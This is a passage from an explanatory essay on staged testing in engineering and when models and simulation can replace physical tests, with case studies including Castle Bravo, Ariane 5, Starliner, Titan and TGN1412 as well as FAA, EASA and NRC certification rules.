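Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7 too:

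⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This also makes tritium and releases a neutron that can cause further reactions, so the bomb had far more usable fuel than its designers had counted.

The predicted range could reflect uncertainty about the processes in the calculation, but not about a reaction that nobody had included. Calculating to more decimal places or running more variations of the same model would still have given an answer near 6 megatons. The full-size test exposed the missing reaction at once.

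It also spread fallout over 7,000 square miles. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that the fallout irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and that public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

A bomb's effects grow at different rates as its yield increases, so a safety margin that was generous for blast could be far too small for fallout. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so 2.5 times the yield extends it by only about 36%. The amount of radioactive material grows roughly in proportion to the energy from splitting atoms, so it could easily have been more than double what the planners expected.

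Planners who base safe distances on a predicted yield rely on the number the test is meant to check. The planners of this test could instead have assumed that all the nuclear material in the bomb would react. They would have had to clear a much larger area, but the safe distances would have been large enough whether or not the designers knew that lithium-7 would react.

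## Arranging the tests in stages

At Castle Bravo, the designers went straight to a full-size explosion, so everyone nearby bore the consequences of the reaction the designers had missed. Engineers can often limit such harm by testing in stages, but only if a bad result at one stage stops or changes the next.

### What a stage needs

Before a stage begins, the team needs a question it can answer from the result and an entry condition that earlier results must meet. It also needs a measurement, a limit at which testing stops, and a person with authority to stop it. The table gives simplified examples.

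| | Composite wing panel | Next speed in a flight test | First human dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does it break where and when the model predicts? | Do vibrations still die away quickly? | Does this dose cause a dangerous reaction? |
| Entry condition | Smaller specimens matched their predictions | Vibrations died away at the last speed | Laboratory and animal results support the dose |
| Measurement | Strain and breaking load | Damping | Symptoms, temperature, blood pressure |
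| Limit | Failure below the predicted load | Damping under a set minimum | One severe reaction |
| Who can stop | Head of structures | Pilot or test director | Doctor in charge |

The team should fix the limit in advance, for the same reason that analysts fix their predictions. A limit can also be too strict. If harmless variation crosses it in 5% of stages, a programme of ten stages has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. People who have seen several false alarms start to explain away real ones. The person who can stop the test should preferably not be the one who loses most from a delay.

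### From small samples to a composite wing

Manufacturers of composite aircraft structures test their designs in a sequence called the building-block approach. Composites need it more than metals do because the factory makes the material and the part at the same time. An aluminium supplier can test a sheet before anyone cuts it, but carbon fibre and resin reach their final strength only when the part cures.

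Engineers begin with coupons, which are inexpensive enough to break by the dozen. They test coupons from different batches, some of them hot and damp. Designers then use a cautious strength value instead of the average. They commonly choose a value that they are 95% confident at least 90% of the material will exceed. For example, if 30 coupons have an average strength of 600 megapascals with a standard deviation of 30, and strength follows a bell curve, the cautious value is 547. With the same average and standard deviation from only five coupons, it falls to 498, because five results leave much more doubt about the true average and spread. The extra coupons therefore let designers count on about 10% more strength.

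The next specimens are single joints and stiffeners, followed by larger assemblies. For a wing, CompositesWorld's *Composites testing as part of a building block approach, Part 2* gives as examples a joint between a metal lug and a composite spar (the main beam along the wing), the spar itself, and a panel with several stiffeners. The full structure is tested last.

At each level, analysts use the results from the level below to predict the next test. If a stiffened panel breaks at a load 12% below the prediction, engineers can look for the cause while the part is still fairly cheap to replace, before anyone builds a wing. Tests at the lower levels can't reveal every problem, because the load on a joint depends on how the structure around it bends. Boeing discovered the problem with the 787's wing join only when it loaded the complete airframe.

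The sequence also depends on making small and large specimens the same way. According to the FAA (2015), manufacturers have to control materials and processes so that coupons, structural details and real components have a similar microstructure and cure. Otherwise, a factory could produce a poor wing even though its coupons were excellent.

### Flying a new aircraft faster

Test pilots increase a new aircraft's speed in steps mainly because of flutter, a vibration that grows because the airflow feeds energy into the wing or tail faster than damping removes it. When something disturbs a wing, the size of the vibration after *n* cycles is roughly

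*A* = *A*₀ e^(−2πζ*n*)

*A*₀ is the vibration's starting size and ζ is the damping ratio. At ζ = 0.04, the vibration shrinks by 22% in each cycle. At ζ = −0.02, a vibration of ten cycles a second grows about 43-fold in three seconds, which could tear the wing off before the pilot reacts. The limit therefore has to apply while damping is still positive.

At each speed, the crew shakes the structure, for example with a quick movement of the controls, and engineers calculate the frequency and damping of the vibration from the sensor readings. If the results are close enough to the prediction, the test director approves a slightly higher speed. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) reviews several decades of techniques for shaking the structure and analyzing its response.

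Suppose damping falls from 5% at 300 knots to 4% at 350 and 3% at 400. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 550 knots. Tech Briefs, a magazine that covers NASA inventions, describes a 15% margin as traditional, which would limit the aircraft to about 480 knots. But damping can also fall slowly and then collapse within a few knots, and Tech Briefs calls damping trends unreliable for this or similar reasons.

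NASA's flutterometer combines a mathematical model of the aircraft with flight data to give a deliberately low estimate of the speed at which flutter begins. NASA researchers tried it on an F/A-18 fighter. Predictions from flight data alone should become highly accurate close to flutter, according to Tech Briefs, but the crew most needs a warning before then. The model is more useful at low speed, provided that the estimate is low enough to allow for the model's errors.

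Testers can go past the limit when nobody is aboard and they have a way to regain control. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) describe flights in which the X-56A, an uncrewed research aircraft, exceeded its flutter speed while an active control system suppressed the vibration.

### Six volunteers, minutes apart

In March 2006, doctors at a London trial unit gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, the first people to receive it. The dose was a small fraction of the amount that had seemed safe in animals, and the volunteers received it minutes apart. About an hour after the infusion, they began to have a severe inflammatory reaction known as a cytokine storm. All six were critically ill within 16 hours, though all survived.

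Later analysis found that the manufacturer had formulated the drug correctly and that it contained no inflammatory contaminants. A subtle difference between the drug's target in humans and in other primates may explain why the animal tests were misleading. Dividing the animal dose by a large number provided a safety margin only if people would respond roughly as the animals had.

Longer gaps between doses would have protected most of the volunteers, even if the dose had been the same and the testers had known no more about the drug. The number of people who receive a drug before the first one falls ill is roughly the delay before symptoms divided by the gap between doses. If symptoms take an hour to appear, about six people receive the drug when doses are ten minutes apart, but only the first does when they are a day apart.

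A British expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended this kind of spacing. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the group advised giving the first dose in such trials to one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop before dosing anyone else. European guidance later adopted this practice, now called sentinel dosing. The group also thought that for drugs affecting the immune system, patients with the disease might be better first subjects than healthy volunteers.

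The group's recommendations covered only first-in-human trials, but Applied Clinical Trials notes that it also wanted added caution when a potentially high-risk drug is given to a distinct new population. Success in one population therefore doesn't automatically qualify a drug for testing in another. The group also asked for access to unpublished trials and reactions, because a company can't act on a warning that another company hasn't shared.

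Sentinel dosing works best against reactions that are common and quick. TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it, so dosing one volunteer first would have revealed the danger. If a drug harms one person in ten, a single sentinel will be unharmed 90% of the time. A gap of one day gives no protection from a reaction that takes a week to appear. Longer gaps make trials slower and more expensive, so doctors have to choose the gap based on what they know about how the drug acts, and they may not know much about a new kind of drug.

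### The case for skipping stages

NASA originally planned to test the Saturn V Moon rocket one stage at a time. It would fly the first stage, then add a working second stage, then the third, and finally the Apollo spacecraft. The plan required four flights, about a year of extra preparation and hundreds of millions of dollars.

Mueller (1963), the new head of crewed spaceflight, dropped this plan in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*. He told engineers to fly the complete vehicle from the start, in two or three tests without a crew, an approach called all-up testing. Mueller had come from a company that worked on the Minuteman missile, on which the Air Force had first used the method. The method had a mixed record on Minuteman, and the first attempt to launch the missile from an underground silo had ended in an explosion.

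Mueller wanted to avoid "dead-end" tests of hardware that would never fly on a real mission. A rocket with a dummy upper stage takes months to prepare and provides no evidence about how the real upper stage works. If each of the three stages has an 80% chance of working, the complete rocket has only a 51% chance of success. But an average flight still tests 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 stages, compared with one stage on the first flight in the original plan.

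Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which developed the rocket, were sceptical. According to *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, they had learned the hard way not to introduce more than one major change between flights. When several new parts fly together, a failure is harder to trace, and a failure early in the flight destroys the later stages before they can be tested. The calculation above also assumes that the stages fail independently, although vibration from one stage can destroy another.

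The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967, but one success was weak evidence for the method. On the second flight, in April 1968, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA still put a crew on the third flight, which reached the Moon.

Mueller's method suited a programme that had already fired its rocket stages on the ground and could accept losing an uncrewed rocket. He also kept the most important division between tests, flying the rocket without people before flying it with them. The London drug trial had no comparable step, because every test of the drug in a human put someone at risk.

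### The part that Ariane 5's testers simulated

Flying the whole system can expose faults in how the parts interact, but engineers would rather find these faults on the ground. On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded.

The cause was in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. Ariane 5 carried two, with software almost unchanged from the smaller Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This had allowed an Ariane 4 countdown to restart quickly, but it had no purpose on Ariane 5. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, so a number related to that speed grew too large for the space the software reserved for it.

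The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed a twentieth of a second later because it was running the same code. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist. The designers had included the backup to protect against random hardware failures, but it could not protect against a mistake in the code that both units ran.

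The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes a sensible sequence of tests, in which engineers tested individual units, then the main computer's software, then the rocket's stages, and finally the whole control system. At each level they were supposed to check what they could not check before. But the supplier never ran the inertial unit through an Ariane 5 flight path, because the partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. In the full flight simulations, engineers replaced the unit with software that imitated it.

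They did this because they considered the unit fully qualified, because artificial signals could not match the precision of its real sensors, and because only a model could imitate certain failures. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid but thought it risky to rely on separate tests and earlier use on Ariane 4. It would have preferred a simulation that included the real unit, even if it was less precise. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

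The simulated unit reflected only what its makers believed about the real one, so the complete simulations could not show whether those beliefs were wrong. Engineers had to check the beliefs at another level of testing, but on Ariane 5 the engineers at each level relied on another level to do it.

### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule failed in a similar way on its first orbital test, an uncrewed flight in December 2019. The capsule set its mission clock at the wrong moment in the countdown, so the clock was 11 hours off, according to SpaceNews. As a result, the capsule did not fire its thrusters as planned after leaving the rocket, and it returned to Earth without reaching the International Space Station.

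Boeing had tested the connection between capsule and rocket. Button reports that Boeing sent electronics loaded with Starliner's flight software to the rocket's maker in Denver to rehearse the launch. But Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* says Boeing divided its tests into small chunks and never simulated the whole journey from launch to docking. Testers who start a simulation in orbit have to set the clock themselves, and they will presumably set it correctly.

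Investigators also found an error in how the software controlled the thrusters on the service module, which the capsule discards before re-entry. SpaceNews reports that the module and capsule could have collided after separating. NASA announced that its joint review with Boeing ended with 80 recommendations. One remedy was end-to-end testing with simulated equipment that was, in NASA's words, "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues".

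Each part still needs proper testing even when the whole mission is run in simulation. Starliner had further trouble on its first crewed flight. *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that an independent team found hardware failures and gaps in qualification, the process of showing that equipment can withstand the conditions of use.

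### Titan

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Its operator, OceanGate, had a nominally staged test programme of analyses, scale-model tests, a pressure test and trial dives. When a stage failed, OceanGate changed the design but moved on without repeating that stage with the new design.

Titan's pressure hull was a carbon fibre cylinder with titanium domes at the ends. A smaller hull of the same shape and material should in theory implode at the same depth as the full-size one, so OceanGate could compare its one-third scale models directly with the calculations. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) gives these results:

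| Test | Predicted implosion depth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model of first design, 2016 | 13,200 metres | Imploded at about 4,200 metres |
| First model of second design, 2020 | 7,500 metres | Imploded at 2,800 metres |
| Second model of second design, 2020 | 7,500 metres | Stopped at 2,500 metres, close to failure |
| Full-size hull of second design, 2021 | 7,500 metres | Held at 4,200 metres, not tested further |

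The two models that imploded did so at about a third of the predicted depth. The calculations assumed perfect geometry and fibre direction, but the 2020 models had wrinkles in the carbon fibre. OceanGate tried to prevent wrinkles in the final hull by curing it in five layers and bonding each to the next. It never built a scale model this way, so the hull that would carry people was the only object made by the new process.

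A new process was a reasonable response to the wrinkles, but it made the earlier models less relevant, including as evidence of how the hull would behave as it weakened. After the accident, the NTSB examined pieces trimmed from the hull during manufacture and found wrinkles, pores and gaps in the adhesive between layers. Building-block testing would probably have shown how much these defects mattered.

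The pressure test went only 9% deeper than the wreck, which lies at about 3,840 metres, whereas the margin for an airliner's wing is 50%. OceanGate's engineers could not safely test deeper because the titanium around the window might have deformed. They also never tested how many dives the hull would survive, although the original goal was 10,000.

Titan then reached the wreck 13 times. Even if the hull had not been weakening, 13 successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 21% per dive, at 95% confidence. And since each dive could damage the hull, earlier successes were weak evidence that the next dive would be safe.

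OceanGate had a stopping rule. Microphone-like sensors counted the small noises that carbon fibre makes as it cracks, and 50 counts in one dive triggered a red warning and an order to abort. The company took its warning levels from the earlier hull and models, which it had built by different methods. The count restarted on every dive and excluded noises at the surface.

On 15 July 2022, at the end of dive 80, people in Titan and on a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of noise and some strain readings jumped, but no alarm sounded on the dives that followed. OceanGate plotted strain against time, which made it hard to compare one dive with another. When the NTSB plotted the same data against depth, it found that parts of the hull had begun to respond differently near the surface but behaved as before at greater depths. This suggested that layers of the hull had separated,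 and that pressure squeezed them back together as Titan descended.

OceanGate's chief executive looked at the data after the bang and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Three years earlier, a previous director had refused to approve an expedition because the first hull had cracked. The company cancelled that expedition but dismissed him shortly afterwards. It had also stopped seeking approval from a classification society, an independent body that checks vessels against technical rules. OceanGate correctly argued that such approval does not ensure safe operation, but it arranged no other independent check.

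The Coast Guard's inquiry into the Titan submersible also blamed OceanGate's methods. The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable* (2025) reports that the inquiry identified the company's failure to follow established engineering protocols for safety, testing and maintenance as the primary factor.

Titan made three more deep dives in 2022, two of them to the wreck. It then spent part of the winter outdoors in Newfoundland, where any water inside the hull could have frozen, and in 2023 a ship towed it through the open ocean instead of carrying it on deck. The NTSB concluded that the hull suffered further damage after dive 82 but could not determine how. Titan's first four dives of 2023 went no deeper than 10 metres. On the fifth, with five people inside, it imploded at about 3,363 metres, a depth it had passed safely many times. OceanGate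 had sent the first hull on some dives without a crew, and an empty dive to full depth at the start of the season could have exposed the damage without killing anyone.

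## Deciding when analysis may replace a test

OceanGate sought no outside approval for Titan, so it could decide which tests to skip. A company that makes airliners, reactors or insulin pumps needs a regulator's approval, and regulators have rules for when a calculation may replace a test. Most of these rules depend on how closely the new system resembles one that has already been tested.

### The American rule for aircraft structures

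Section 25.307 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers of large aircraft to show that the structure is strong enough in every critical loading condition. They may rely on analysis only if the structure is like those for which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Otherwise they must run tests. According to the FAA, the rule's basic intent has not changed since the early 1940s, before engineers had finite element programs.

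Even a powerful program therefore needs evidence that it is reliable. Under the FAA's circular on the rule, standard engineering formulas count as reliable where the load paths (the routes forces take through a structure) are well defined. A finite element model of a complex modern structure counts as reliable only if full-scale ground or flight tests have validated it.

The circular sorts structures into three classes:

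| Class | Relation to tested designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different materials, geometry or load paths, or behaviour that validated analysis doesn't predict well | Analysis plus new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Comparable design and materials | Analysis validated by earlier tests, plus limited new tests |
| Derivative | Nearly identical design, materials and stress levels | Analysis supported by earlier tests |

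Suppose a manufacturer raises an aircraft's permitted weight and thickens some parts and fasteners to carry the higher loads. If the materials and general layout stay the same, the original tests may be enough. If the manufacturer also changes the spacing of the wing ribs, it has to rework much of the finite element model, and the FAA may want more tests.

A manufacturer can save a lot of money by getting its structure into a lower class, so the FAA makes it justify the choice. The manufacturer has to compare loads, strains, materials and deflections with those of the tested structure, and show how far the new stresses exceed the tested ones. A part also needs more testing if its failure would endanger the whole aircraft.

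A manufacturer can also show compliance by tests alone, but the FAA doesn't fully rely on a physical test result either. If a part has only one load path, the single specimen tested might be stronger than average, so for metal parts the FAA suggests raising the flight loads by 15%. A part that would normally have to hold 150% of limit load then has to hold 172.5%.

When a test is meant to validate an analysis, the FAA wants the manufacturer to find out why any measurements disagree with the predictions, even if the structure held the load. If the structure fails early, the need for another test depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and whether the test data can validate the analysis. Regulators reasoned similarly when they accepted an analysis of the A380's strengthened wing.

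### EASA's draft policy

EASA's draft memorandum CM-S-014, *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), approaches the same problem by comparing a model's validation domain, the conditions in which it has been checked, with the conditions in which the manufacturer wants to use it.

Sometimes the intended use lies entirely inside the validation domain. This can be true even of a new aircraft, once its own tests have covered the most severe load cases and the model is used only for milder ones.

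At the other extreme, the intended use lies outside the domain. In EASA's example, a manufacturer has validated a model of bird strikes on metal structures and wants to use it for a composite structure. Damage begins and spreads differently in composites, so the manufacturer has to change the model and then collect new test data.

EASA calls partial overlap the most challenging case. The heavier version of an approved aircraft is an example, because some of its loads exceed those in the original tests. EASA mentions the possible rule of testing whenever the calculated strain exceeds, say, 80% of the permitted maximum. Under that rule, the true strain in an untested part could be up to 25% higher than calculated without exceeding the limit. This protects well against a somewhat inaccurate model, but not against one that leaves out a way the part can fail.

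EASA also wants manufacturers to add up minor changes. Ten successive 2% increases in a load raise it by 22% in total, although none would justify a new test by itself.

The draft acknowledges that these decisions depend on engineering judgement and can lead to long discussions, so it urges manufacturers to agree on the evidence early. It calls for information on the analysts' training and experience as well as their results. It also says manufacturers should keep the data while the design is in service, which may mean storing old computers and software to rerun the model.

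EASA has been slow to settle this policy. It published the draft memorandum in July 2020, and *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026) still lists it under future developments. Even the final version would not be binding. Herman and Doeland, two EASA specialists, say in their presentation *Reliability of Composite Analysis* that manufacturers of composite airframes still rely heavily on physical testing. They propose to work out how much testing is enough, first for new structures similar to existing ones and perhaps later for novel ones. Regulators and manufacturers seem to agree that a validated model can replace some tests, but they have more trouble agreeing on how far a design can depart from the tested one before the model is no longer valid.

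### Replacing part of a flight test

Certification by analysis is also making progress in flight testing, mostly for modified aircraft. For example, a draft change to the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes*, prepared after September 2025, concerns vibration at high speed.

Mounting a large antenna housing on an approved airliner disturbs the airflow. Near the speed of sound, shock waves can form around the housing, and the flow behind them can separate from the surface and shake the tail. The FAA previously considered a flight test the only valid way to rule this out. A pilot had to fly the modified aircraft at its demonstrated dive speed, which is higher than any speed permitted in service.

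Under the draft, the company may be able to avoid that dive by comparing its modification with similar approved ones, calculating the airflow, and analyzing the vibration that the airflow would cause. It still has to fly the aircraft up to the maximum operating speed, which covers the speeds passengers will experience, so analysis would replace only the most dangerous part of the test. The manufacturer of an entirely new aircraft type still has to fly it to the dive speed.

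The company must first validate its airflow model, preferably against flight data, on test cases that the FAA has agreed to in advance. If the model predicts no significant shocks around the new antenna housing and wind tunnel measurements confirm this, that still doesn't show that the model would have predicted a shock if there had been one. The FAA therefore also wants a comparison with another shape that does produce significant shocks.

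Flutter shows why regulators can't demand flight tests for everything. Garcia says that large aeroplanes must be free of flutter up to 1.15 times their design dive speed. Test pilots don't fly that fast, so manufacturers have to show the last part of the margin by calculation. For light aircraft, she says flight tests alone are normally unreliable evidence, because the pilot may fail to excite the dangerous vibration. But she also calls the flight test the "last safety net". A small local change can cause flutter in a distant part of the aircraft, where an analyst may not think to look.

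Engineers are still writing guidance for other kinds of simulation. SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) covers aircraft systems but not structures. Regulators approve pilot-training simulators for training, so a company that wants to use an approved one as certification evidence has to show that the simulator is good enough for that purpose.

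### Why the error margins are still unknown

Supporters of certification by analysis acknowledge its current limits. Alonso told Button in about 2022 that the models were not accurate enough to replace flight tests for many of the conditions in which an aircraft must be certified, and that nobody knew their margin of error. He thought regulators would need an account of the uncertainty from every source, and that none of the research on estimating model errors was ready for use.

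The amount of computing required explains part of the problem. Alonso said that simulating a whole aircraft in cruise takes two to four hours on 500 processor cores with the usual method. An analyst has to repeat the calculation many times to see how small changes in wind, temperature and wing shape affect the result. A thousand repeats at three hours each would take 1.5 million core-hours for one flight condition. Near the stall, where the usual method is poor, the better method needs 10,000 to 100,000 cores for a single simulation. Alonso expected that running 100,000 simulations would not become normal for another 10 to 15 years.

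Faster computers will help with uncertain inputs but not with errors in the equations. Analysts can estimate those errors only from measurements, ideally in the same kind of airflow as the one being simulated.

*Research and Development on Aircraft Certification DX(Flyability)* (2025), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, describes a plan for stability and control. JAXA would simulate a huge number of combinations of control-surface positions, compare the results with flight test data, and write guidelines from the findings. It has also varied the mesh and the coefficients of its turbulence model to see how much the results change. This helps estimate uncertainty within one kind of model, but every version of that model could still share the same mistake.

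Regulators also have to judge the software. Doeland told Button that EASA doesn't know enough to assess every program and lacks the resources to learn. EASA has pressed software developers to set their own quality standards, and it tends to trust widely used programs more than in-house ones because many users are likely to find the bugs. Trusting widely used programs is reasonable, but it doesn't protect against engineers misusing a sound program, as happened at Sleipner.

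### New reactors need data or a prototype

American nuclear regulation has a similar rule for unfamiliar designs, section 50.43(e). It applies to reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled ones licensed before 1997, or that use simplified, passive or other innovative safety features, as Westinghouse's passive reactors do. The text cited here is the early June 2026 version in eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, which is continuously updated.

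The applicant can choose between two routes, one of which is to show by analysis, tests, experience or some combination that each safety feature works and that the features don't interfere with each other. An applicant taking this route can't rely entirely on calculation, because it must also have enough data to assess the analytical tools over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents. The APEX tests supplied such data.

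The other route is to build and test a prototype plant. The eCFR defines a prototype as a plant similar to the final design in all features and size, but it may have extra safety features to protect the public and staff during testing. The NRC can restrict where the prototype is built and how it operates. A prototype avoids having to scale up results from a small model, but it is expensive and exposes people nearby to a reactor that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

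The rule doesn't define how much data is enough. A fixed amount would be hard to justify, since a new fuel and a new pipe layout involve different unknowns. But without one, an applicant can't be sure in advance which tests will satisfy the NRC.

In April 2026 the NRC proposed a third route (Nuclear News, *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*, 2026). The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense can authorize certain reactors themselves, such as demonstration projects. An applicant could cite such an authorization and successful testing of the design, according to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs*. The applicant would have to explain how this meets the NRC's requirements and address any change in the design, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind its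 safety case. Jeremy Bowen, who directs the NRC's office for advanced reactors, said the agency would build on the earlier testing rather than repeat it.

This makes sense to the extent that the NRC receives measurements it can use. Another department's authorization of a reactor is much weaker evidence, because that department may have accepted a higher risk at a remote site. A demonstration reactor that has run smoothly for a year also provides little information about how it would respond to a broken pipe or a loss of power, unless operators deliberately tested those conditions.

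### Simulated patients in place of animals

Simulation has replaced an entire stage of testing in the treatment of type 1 diabetes. People with this disease can't make enough insulin to control their blood sugar. An artificial pancreas measures blood sugar with a sensor, calculates the insulin dose with an algorithm, and delivers it through a pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, so developers need good evidence before they connect the device to a person.

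Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator with 300 virtual patients, split equally between adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is a set of values in equations that describe how food and insulin change blood sugar. The values vary between patients because real people differ in how strongly they respond to insulin. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in place of animal trials for testing insulin-dosing algorithms, but developers still had to run human trials.

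The simulator had an easier standard to meet than a simulation that replaces the test of a finished wing, because the animal trials it replaced are themselves only a model of what will happen in people. Animal trials can mislead, and those for TGN1412 did not predict the harm it did to volunteers. A few dogs also can't represent the differences between an adult and a small child. The simulator therefore had to predict human responses at least as well as animals do, but not well enough to make human trials unnecessary, which would be much harder.

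Its makers later improved how it represents very low blood sugar, the condition that matters most for safety. The earlier version was still useful for rejecting bad algorithms. If an algorithm gives dangerous doses to many virtual patients, its developer can fix it before anyone is hurt. If it does well in all 300, human trials can start with more confidence, but they will still expose the algorithm to blocked tubes, illness, exercise and people who misjudge how much they have eaten.

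### Five kinds of evidence for automated driving

The United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle regulations has developed an approach to validating automated driving that doesn't accept simulation alone. Simulation covers many traffic situations, including ones too dangerous to stage. Track tests check selected situations with a real vehicle, and road tests expose it to unscripted traffic. Auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety and whether its safety argument is coherent. After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report problems. The forum planned to adopt a global regulation based on these methods in June 2026.

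Each method can correct another. Assessors can repeat a track test in the simulator and see whether the virtual car brakes at the same moment as the real one. Reports from vehicles in service can add situations that the simulator's makers never considered. Audits help prevent a manufacturer from testing only the situations in which its vehicle does well.

The approach doesn't specify how much weight to give each kind of evidence. An assessor with a million successful simulated journeys, 50 track tests and one strange result on the road has no formula for combining them. However, statisticians do have a formula for combining simulations and physical tests of the same quantity.

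### Combining simulated and physical results

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know an automated car's average stopping distance over all the road conditions it will meet. It picks *n* conditions at random, measures the stopping distance in each, and simulates the same *n* conditions. Then it simulates many thousands more. The combined estimate is

*Ȳ* − β(*X̄* − μ)

*Ȳ* is the average measured distance and *X̄* is the average simulated distance in the same conditions. μ is the average simulated distance over all the conditions, and β is how much the measured distance changes, on average, when the simulated distance changes by a metre.

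Suppose the measured average is 41 metres and the simulated average for the same conditions is 39. Over all the conditions, the simulated average is 37. The manufacturer evidently picked harder conditions than usual, which added about 2 metres to the simulated average. If β is 1.1, the corrected estimate is 41 − 1.1 × 2 = 38.8 metres. The simulation gives distances that are about 2 metres too short, but this does no harm because the method uses only differences between simulated results.

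Statisticians call this method control variates. If ρ is the correlation between the paired results, the simulation accounts for a fraction ρ² of the variation between real tests. The physical tests have to average out only the rest, so the variance of the estimate falls by the factor

1 − ρ²

| Correlation ρ | 1 − ρ² | Physical tests that give the precision of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 75 |
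| 0.7 | 0.51 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 2 |

A simulation saves few physical tests if it is mediocre and almost all of them if it is very good. The table assumes that simulated runs are plentiful. With 19 physical tests, a ρ of 0.9 and only 81 simulated runs in total, the variance would be twice what the formula gives. With 8,100 simulated runs, it would be only 1% larger.

The manufacturer doesn't know ρ until it has run paired tests. If 19 pairs show a correlation of 0.9, and the results are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.96. The 19 tests might therefore be worth between 44 and 250 tests without simulation. The pairs must also be ones that analysts did not use to tune the simulation, or the correlation will look higher than it is.

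### Why this helps less with rare failures

A safety claim is usually about how often the system fails, so the correlation has to be between simulated and real failures. Suppose a simulator reproduces 80% of the real crashes but also shows nine false crashes for each real one it reproduces. When crashes are rare, ρ² is roughly the share of real crashes that the simulator reproduces times the share of its simulated crashes that are real, or 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The simulation then reduces the number of physical tests by only 8%.

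A simulator may predict stopping distances very well on nearly every road and still miss the patch of black ice or the sensor error that causes a crash. Those few cases account for most of the risk but hardly affect the correlation between simulated and measured stopping distances, so a high correlation in ordinary driving isn't enough to justify replacing a test.

Even if failures in simulation and failures on the road had a correlation of 0.9, a lot of road testing would remain. Measuring the human rate of road deaths to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving without a simulator. With a simulator that accurate, it would still take about 1.7 billion miles, roughly six times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had travelled by the end of June 2026.

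The developer would also struggle to show that the correlation was 0.9. If a car fails once in 1,000 tests, then 1,000 paired tests will contain about one real failure, which is too few to estimate a correlation. If neither the car nor the simulator fails in any of the pairs, the correlation is undefined.

Developers can do better by measuring something that varies in every test, such as how close the car came to hitting anything. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they provide more pairs. Developers then need evidence that near misses in the simulator and on the road have the same causes, and that these causes also lead to crashes.

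Simulation is still valuable for finding rare failures. One simulated crash can lead engineers to a fault, which they can confirm with a single physical test. Finding the fault helps them make the system safer, although they still won't know how often the system will fail.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The strongest case for relying on simulation comes from US nuclear weapons. The United States last tested one by exploding it in September 1992. Since then the weapons have aged and engineers have replaced many of their parts, but the directors of the weapons laboratories must still report every year on whether the weapons are safe and will work. To judge this, they rely heavily on simulations run on some of the world's largest computers.

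They also have the results of more than 1,000 earlier nuclear tests. Scientists simulate old tests with new codes and compare the results with the original measurements. A code that has to reproduce many explosions of different designs is much less likely to match by chance than one adjusted to fit a single test. The weapons now in service descend from designs that the United States exploded before 1992, so in the FAA's terms they are closer to derivative structures than to new ones.

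Physical experiments have also continued. In underground chambers in Nevada, scientists use explosives to compress plutonium in arrangements that can't sustain a chain reaction. X-ray machines photograph the implosion of mock weapons that contain other metals in place of the nuclear material. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers heat and compress small capsules of hydrogen fuel until the hydrogen fuses. Every year engineers take some weapons apart to look for corrosion and cracks, and the armed forces fly missiles and bombs without live warheads.

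A reactor engineer would call most of these separate-effects tests. The integral test would be a nuclear explosion, but the laboratories calculate the outcome instead of setting one off.

They express their confidence using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. A modern weapon has two stages, and the first must release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose the first stage must release at least 7 units and the codes predict 10 (the numbers are invented). The margin *M* is 3. If the combined uncertainty *U* in the two figures is 1.5, the ratio *M*/*U* is 2, and the weapon should work even if the codes are off by the full uncertainty.

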